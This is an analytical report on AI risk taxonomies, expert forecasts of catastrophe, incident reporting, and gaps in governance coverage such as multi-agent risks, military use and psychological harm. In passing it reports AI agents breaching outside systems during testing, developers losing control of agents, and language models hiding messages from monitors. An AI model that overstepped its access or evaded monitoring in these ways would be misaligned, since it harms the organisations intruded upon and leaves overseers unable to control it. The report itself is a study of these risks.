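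GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that the rules should cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm officials with trivial cases, and GovAI would reserve independent investigations for cases that are serious enough. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law.

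There may be many more such events. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI had told officials it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that it had investigated openly and that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. No court has ruled on the claim, and some of the cases may be minor.

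Public databases depend on such disclosures. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts all three of the July incidents in a single entry and attributes them to a malfunction. The entry therefore adds one to a count of about 17,600 and is not counted as a deliberate attack. Matias and Zhang point out that openly available models are even harder to track, because their developers cannot see what happens after people download them.

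### Biological weapons

Tests have measured a great deal of AI capability relevant to biological weapons, and there is some evidence from tests with people, but no known real-world harm. In April 2025, researchers published a test of practical virology. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, and trials with people have so far found smaller effects. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a study of 100 biologists and students who planned parts of a hypothetical attack. Those with access to GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance.

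A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested the question more directly. The research group Active Site had 153 beginners attempt a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Half could use AI models, and half had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

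This trial provides the best evidence of the three about beginners, and it gives some reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made laboratory work much easier for them. It could not rule out a moderate effect, and it did not test trained biologists, who might gain more. The models are also more than a year old, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced stricter biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would seriously help an attacker. These precautions are not evidence that harm occurred. The 2023 prediction hasn't come true, but too few years have passed for that to be much evidence against it.

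### What 272 experts expected

If we can't estimate how likely the worst outcomes are from incidents, we can ask people who study those outcomes. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study from September to November 2025. The experts rated the MIT Repository's 24 risks over three rounds, revising their answers as they saw each other's, and 214 completed all three.

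Each expert rated only risks in areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines catastrophic harm to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

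The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments continue as they are, and in the second they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
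| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The five averages are within 0.05 of each other, so their order means little. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if no new measures were taken. Even with practical measures, all 24 stayed above 5%.

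The panel could rate only the risks on the Repository's list, so a danger missing from that list could not have scored highly. The ratings also depend on how the categories are worded, because an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The final ratings are not fully independent, since each expert had seen the others' answers. Sharing answers can correct misunderstandings but also spread mistakes.

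Many readers will find the probabilities too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

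Saeri and colleagues reply that the tournaments used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. They also say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. The first point is fair, but the second is less reassuring because a factor of ten separates a 20% chance from a 2% chance, and a government might respond very differently to the two.

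The definition of catastrophe probably explains part of the disagreement. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which puts a million deaths at more than $10 trillion. The study's financial threshold is about a hundredth of that. The team raised it from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than that in damage each year. If panellists added up losses over the five years, a risk that cost $20 billion a year would reach the threshold without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

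Combining the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake. If each risk had a 10% chance, that calculation would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The study did not include a question about this, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it, because one disaster could fall under several categories and the same conditions could cause many disasters.

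The experts answered before the 2026 incidents, so their concern about dangerous capabilities was not a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. The breach fits that category, but it fell far short of the study's definition of a catastrophe, so it does little to confirm the 21.5% figure.

The forecasts as a whole will be easier to judge by September 2030. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of producing a catastrophe if nobody takes new measures, and the other six more than 5%. That implies catastrophes in at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1 categories on average, however closely the risks are linked. If there are none by then, the panel was probably too pessimistic, although strong links between the risks or effective new safeguards would make that result less surprising.

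## What the lists leave out

The Delphi panel could rate only the 24 risks it was given, and several of those hardly appear on other lists. Fraud and misinformation, by contrast, appear on many lists but get less space than their share of incidents would suggest.

### Two counts of the gaps

The 65-document version of *The AI Risk Repository* gives the share of documents that mention each of the 24 subdomains. A second project used a language model to look for the same 24 risks in about 1,000 laws, bills, standards and other AI governance documents from AGORA, an archive that CSET maintains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports the five risks covered by the most governance documents and the five covered by the fewest.

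| Risk | Share of risk lists | Governance documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | Among the five least covered |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | Among the five least covered |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | In neither group |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | In neither group |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | In neither group |
| Governance failure | 30% | Among the five most covered, but unreliable |
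| Lack of transparency | 33% | Among the five most covered |
| Devaluation of human effort | 35% | Among the five least covered |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 37% | Among the five most covered |
| Environmental harm | 38% | Among the five least covered |
| Power centralisation | 41% | Among the five least covered |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Among the five most covered |
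| Compromise of privacy | 59% | Among the five most covered |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | In neither group |

AI welfare and multi-agent risks rank near the bottom in both counts. AI welfare concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, and multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, two documents (3%) cover AI welfare and three (5%) cover multi-agent risks, including a paper by Hammond and colleagues that covers only multi-agent risks. The Repository has since added at least one more document on failures among interacting agents, so the current share for multi-agent risks may be slightly higher.

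If the two counts were unrelated, the chance of finding both of these risks among the five least covered of the 24 would be only about 4%. The match is probably not a coincidence, but it doesn't show that researchers and officials separately considered these risks and dismissed them. Both subjects are fairly new, and few researchers or officials had reason to write about them until recently.

The counts differ most on power centralisation, which is the joint seventh most common risk in the Repository but among the five rarest in the governance documents. Environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort show a similar difference. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is, whether technical or legal tools exist for it, and how closely it matches an established regulatory concept. Privacy has had its own laws for decades, while no regulator has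 a standard test for the devaluation of human effort.

The archive's scope probably explains part of the gap. AGORA includes only documents that directly and substantively address AI, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. It would leave out an old competition law that a court could use to break up an AI monopoly, or an emissions rule for the power station that supplies a data centre. Governments may therefore have more ways to deal with these risks than the count includes.

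The results also mostly describe the United States, since most of the documents come from its federal bodies, and many are proposals that may never become law. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the team chose its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The classifier tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a text uses the language of governance, and an earlier page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the result for governance failure was unreliable. That page also gave environmental harm the number that belongs to pollution of the information ecosystem. The current page names environmental harm without a number, so it is slightly uncertain which of the two belongs in the bottom five.

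*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a smaller exercise published as an online post, gives some support to the finding on economic risks. It scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 if the instrument ignores the risk to 3 if it has provisions and enforcement for it. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero. The scores are one author's judgement, but the author did not use the MIT team's classifier.

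Many of these harms are missing from the lists because they are hard to test for in a model, no single developer can fix them, they build up slowly, or they occur in settings that a law excludes.

### Jobs, power and the limits of testing

A company can find out whether a model will write malicious software by asking it to. But prompting it can't show whether it will put translators out of work, because that depends on its price, on what employers decide, and on whether new jobs appear. Concentration of power depends even less on the model itself. The same model could make one company dominant if nobody else had it, or weaken that company if thousands of competitors could run it.

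Power centralisation is common in risk lists but rare in governance documents. This may be because researchers need only a good argument to include a risk, while regulators need something an inspector can check. Company frameworks are stricter still. OpenAI, for example, tracks a risk only if the company can measure it.

Experts do not expect the neglected risks to be easy to reduce. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, panellists put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment at more than 10% each, even with practical measures. One panellist called power centralisation "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone", because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. MIT's summary of the study suggests that such problems may require competition policy and labour protections.

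Testing the finished model also misses harm done during its development. The AI Incident Database includes the case of data annotators in Nairobi who reported lasting psychological trauma after labelling graphic sexual and violent text for OpenAI's safety systems. Their work could help those systems pass every test. Harms at this stage get little space in the literature. Only 13% of the risks in the 65-document Repository arise before deployment.

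Environmental harm doesn't fit this explanation, because a data centre's electricity use is much easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive. A more likely reason for its low coverage in AI governance documents is that energy and environmental agencies handle it under other laws.

### When agents interact

Some failures occur only when AI systems interact. *The AI Risk Repository* describes an experiment, reported by Hammond and colleagues, in which some driving models were trained on American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles and others on Indian ones. All the models were trying to clear a path, but together they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Each might have done well among cars that followed its own convention, so a developer who tested one model alone could have missed the problem.

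The Repository calls this kind of failure miscoordination. Conflict is another kind, in which agents with different goals compete harmfully, for example over shared resources. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to. Researchers have shown that language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text without an equally capable monitoring system detecting them. Pricing agents from competing shops might also learn to keep prices high because it is profitable, even if nobody told them to.

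A company's framework does little to address such cases because it covers the company's own models. The agents that shared discoveries on a message board all belonged to OpenAI, which could shut them down. If agents from five companies met in an online marketplace, each company could control only its own. The marketplace's operator might be able to set rules for all the agents, but most frameworks and laws apply to developers.

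The count for multi-agent risks therefore seems to be low because the subject is new and no one is clearly responsible for it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the governance of AI agents as "in its infancy", with only a handful of researchers. Yet specialists ranked research on multi-agent interactions highly in *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about priorities for AI reliability and security. The survey multiplied each topic's importance by how tractable it seemed, so the high rank may partly mean that the research looks feasible.

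Competitive dynamics pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Any developer can slow down to make its models safer, but Saeri and colleagues point out that the developer bears the burden alone while everyone benefits. A company that listed "the race between us and our competitors" would be naming a risk it could not remove by changing its own model.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Unlike multi-agent risks, overreliance on AI is reasonably well covered in the lists, but there was a gap in what companies monitored. Overreliance appears in 32% of the Repository's documents, and the subdomain's description includes emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI systems. A news article archived by the AI Incident Database reports that updates to ChatGPT in 2025 increased its use and made it reply more like a friend and confidant. OpenAI's investigators were looking for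 fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Slow harms are easy to miss when reviewers judge messages one at a time. A reviewer could read all 300 messages that a chatbot sent a lonely user in a month and find each one acceptable, even though together they had encouraged a delusion or replaced the user's friends. Fraud investigators can often start from a single transaction, but to detect this kind of harm, a company would have to study long conversations. To measure how often the chatbot was the cause, it would also need to compare its users with similar people who did not use it.

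Incident records have the same weakness. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the AI Incident Tracker's severity scale, covers individual incidents and misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. At one point, the Initiative reported that only one incident in the collection had scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

The Delphi results suggest that overreliance may also be hard to rate. It came eighth of 24 when all panellists chose the three risks that most concerned them, but 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about vivid risks outside their own field, or may care about something the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation is plausible because none of the scale's ten kinds of harm was psychological. Someone who expected chatbots to leave millions of people isolated and distressed,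 without many deaths or large financial losses, would have had trouble expressing that as a score.

### Military use

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act's recitals explain that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include much of what the US armed forces do.

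These exclusions affect lists that people write to comply with the law. A company that follows the EU's Code has to consider whether a terrorist could use its model to make a chemical weapon, but nothing in the Code's four fixed risks requires it to consider whether an army using the same model would misidentify a target. NIST's twelve risks have no separate entry for such errors either.

The exclusions are deliberate, but governments do not ignore the subject. CSET lists national security among the sectors that the AGORA documents cover most, and many of those documents come from US federal bodies, which write a great deal about defence. This material is mostly in separate documents with their own vocabulary, which the people who compile general risk lists may not read. The Repository could not have included specialist military taxonomies in any case, because it excludes documents confined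 to one sector.

General lists do include weapons, but usually as something criminals or hostile states might use. The Repository puts lethal autonomous weapons under malicious actors, a heading that fits poorly when a soldier acting lawfully makes a mistake. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in the Delphi study, where one category covered both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. The panel rated national security among the most vulnerable sectors, but its ratings cannot show which of these dangers the panellists had in mind.

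### Three additions to a harm scale

The MIT AI Risk Initiative recently filled some gaps in its AI Incident Tracker's harm scale by adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The scale now has thirteen types of harm, up from the ten the team used in a study published on June 30, 2026.

CSET's first taxonomy of AI incidents, from 2021, included psychological harm, but CSET left it out of the second edition. Annotators had found psychological harm in 18 of about 100 incidents, compared with 17 for physical harm and 12 for financial harm, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) explains that the team gave priority to intangible harms that were frequent, interested the AI and policy community, and were relatively easy to assess.

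Psychological harm was frequent in CSET's own data, so CSET most likely left it out because it is hard to assess. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators often disagreed about intangible harms. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might say it distressed the referee or the fans. Hoffmann and Frase stated that they were not tracking psychological harm and that a later edition might.

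The Tracker based its original ten categories on CSET's work, and the Delphi study adapted its scale from the same source. Neither had a category for psychological harm. Omissions can therefore be copied just as categories can. Both MIT projects probably inherited one decision about what was easy to label, so the shared omission doesn't show that two teams judged psychological harm unimportant.

The other two additions seem to separate harms that the old scale recorded poorly. Another CSET edition, described by the AI Incident Database, put sexual abuse material under "detrimental content" with scam emails and insults, and recorded separately whether a child was involved. On the Delphi study's version of the scale, offensive content had to affect thousands of people to reach the middle level, unless it was targeted harassment, so a sexual image of one child would probably have scored two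 out of five. Damage to people's grasp of the facts appeared clearly only at the top level of the same column, as a "global breakdown of truth and trust".

The Initiative does not explain why it made the additions, but recent incidents are a plausible reason. The AI Incident Database's report for August to October 2025 listed 38 incidents related to "epistemic integrity harms", which the database had begun to track more actively. Reports of users developing delusions had also increased in 2025, and sexual deepfakes had become common enough for the database's editor to group them separately. If these reports led to the change, it was based on evidence, as changes to a risk list should be.

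Copying may also have played a part, since the Tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's records and its team would have seen the word "epistemic" there. A new law or a funder's request could have prompted the change too, just as the incidents could. The team could publish the number of incidents that score above negligible only in the three new categories. A large number would show that the old scale missed a lot, which would justify the change whatever prompted it.

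### The human-rights critique

Some critics think that adding categories does not address the main problem. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that much of the debate treats risk as an objective property of AI models, although a list of risks reflects what institutions with their own incentives choose to name and measure. It also argues that words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" direct attention to technical fixes and away from the rights of the people affected.

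If an AI system unfairly rejects a job applicant, this would be classified as discrimination on a typical risk list, and the usual response would be to retrain the model or test it for bias. A human-rights approach would also cover whether the applicant can find out what happened, challenge the decision and receive compensation. The developer could fix the model without the applicant being able to do any of this.

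Domino and Weedon use the Hugging Face breach as an example. Early accounts described a rogue agent, although people had designed the test, configured its controls and failed to act on a warning in May. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, even though they described several of those decisions. Domino and Weedon argue that people who think of risk as something inside the model will leave AI companies and technical experts to manage it.

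Other evidence supports part of this argument. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and colleagues (2025) object that much of the literature fails to address who is affected and how the harm arises. They sorted 499 incidents partly by who experienced the harm. Popchanovska and colleagues had to add categories such as court action and compensation to a list of safeguards, and these also concern what happens to people after a system fails.

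The criticism does not apply to every list, though. In the 65-document Repository, 39% of risks have a human cause and 41% an AI one, so the model is not the only source of risk in this literature. The Repository's most common subdomain, unfair discrimination, is a human-rights issue. The criticism fits company frameworks much better, because most of them begin with what a model can do and end with a safeguard for that model.

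The usual defence of these omissions is that a framework has to be limited to be usable. An engineer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which result would stop the release, and "respect human rights" does not specify one. Hoffmann and Frase describe a similar conflict between recording all the details of an incident and grouping incidents that are alike. Surveys also have to limit their categories. Delphi panellists could give up to 38 numbers for each risk they rated: ten for severity, 14 for the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and 14 for different industries. Splitting the 24 categories into 48 would have doubled the work for anyone who rated them all.

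This is a good reason for an engineer's checklist to be short, but it does not justify using that checklist to decide what a whole company or government should worry about. A company can use a narrow framework for releases and a separate process for complaints, compensation and labour conditions in its supply chain. The critics' point still applies if the narrow framework gets the staff, the board's attention and the legal force, while the other process is written down but seldom carried out.

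### Scope limits, blind spots and rare risks

A list may omit a risk deliberately or because nobody considered it. The clearest sign of a deliberate omission is a stated reason, preferably with a note of who handles the excluded risk. The AI Act's military exemption meets this standard. So does the International AI Safety Report's 2026 decision to leave broader concerns such as bias to a United Nations panel, provided the panel covers them.

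When someone reuses a list of risks, readers may not learn what the original compiler deliberately left out. CSET said that it was not tracking psychological harm, but a reader of the later ten-category scales would have seen only the headings, with no explanation of the omission. A published list of rejected risks would prevent this, but few compilers provide one, and most companies do not even describe how they look for new risks.

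How often lists mention a risk is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity in the Delphi study, but they appear in only 21% and 25% of the Repository's documents. The loss of a shared view of reality, part of the information-ecosystem subdomain, appears in 16%, but 21.6% of panellists chose it as one of their three main concerns, the same share as chose dangerous capabilities. The panel could be wrong about all three risks, but its members did not consider them minor.

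The panel's low ratings for AI welfare are a special case because the severity scale had no place for harm to an AI system. The instructions told panellists to adapt the column on human and civil rights instead. Many found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. When asked who was responsible, panellists disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures and warned against reading the ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals because the scale had no place for that either.

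Some possible harms are rare on lists because they are unlikely or trivial, so neglect alone does not show that a risk is serious. Deciding which harms deserve more attention requires evidence about the harms themselves. Researchers can collect that evidence for interacting agents by running several systems together and recording what happens. Evidence about AI welfare is much harder to obtain because there is no agreed way to tell whether an AI system can suffer.
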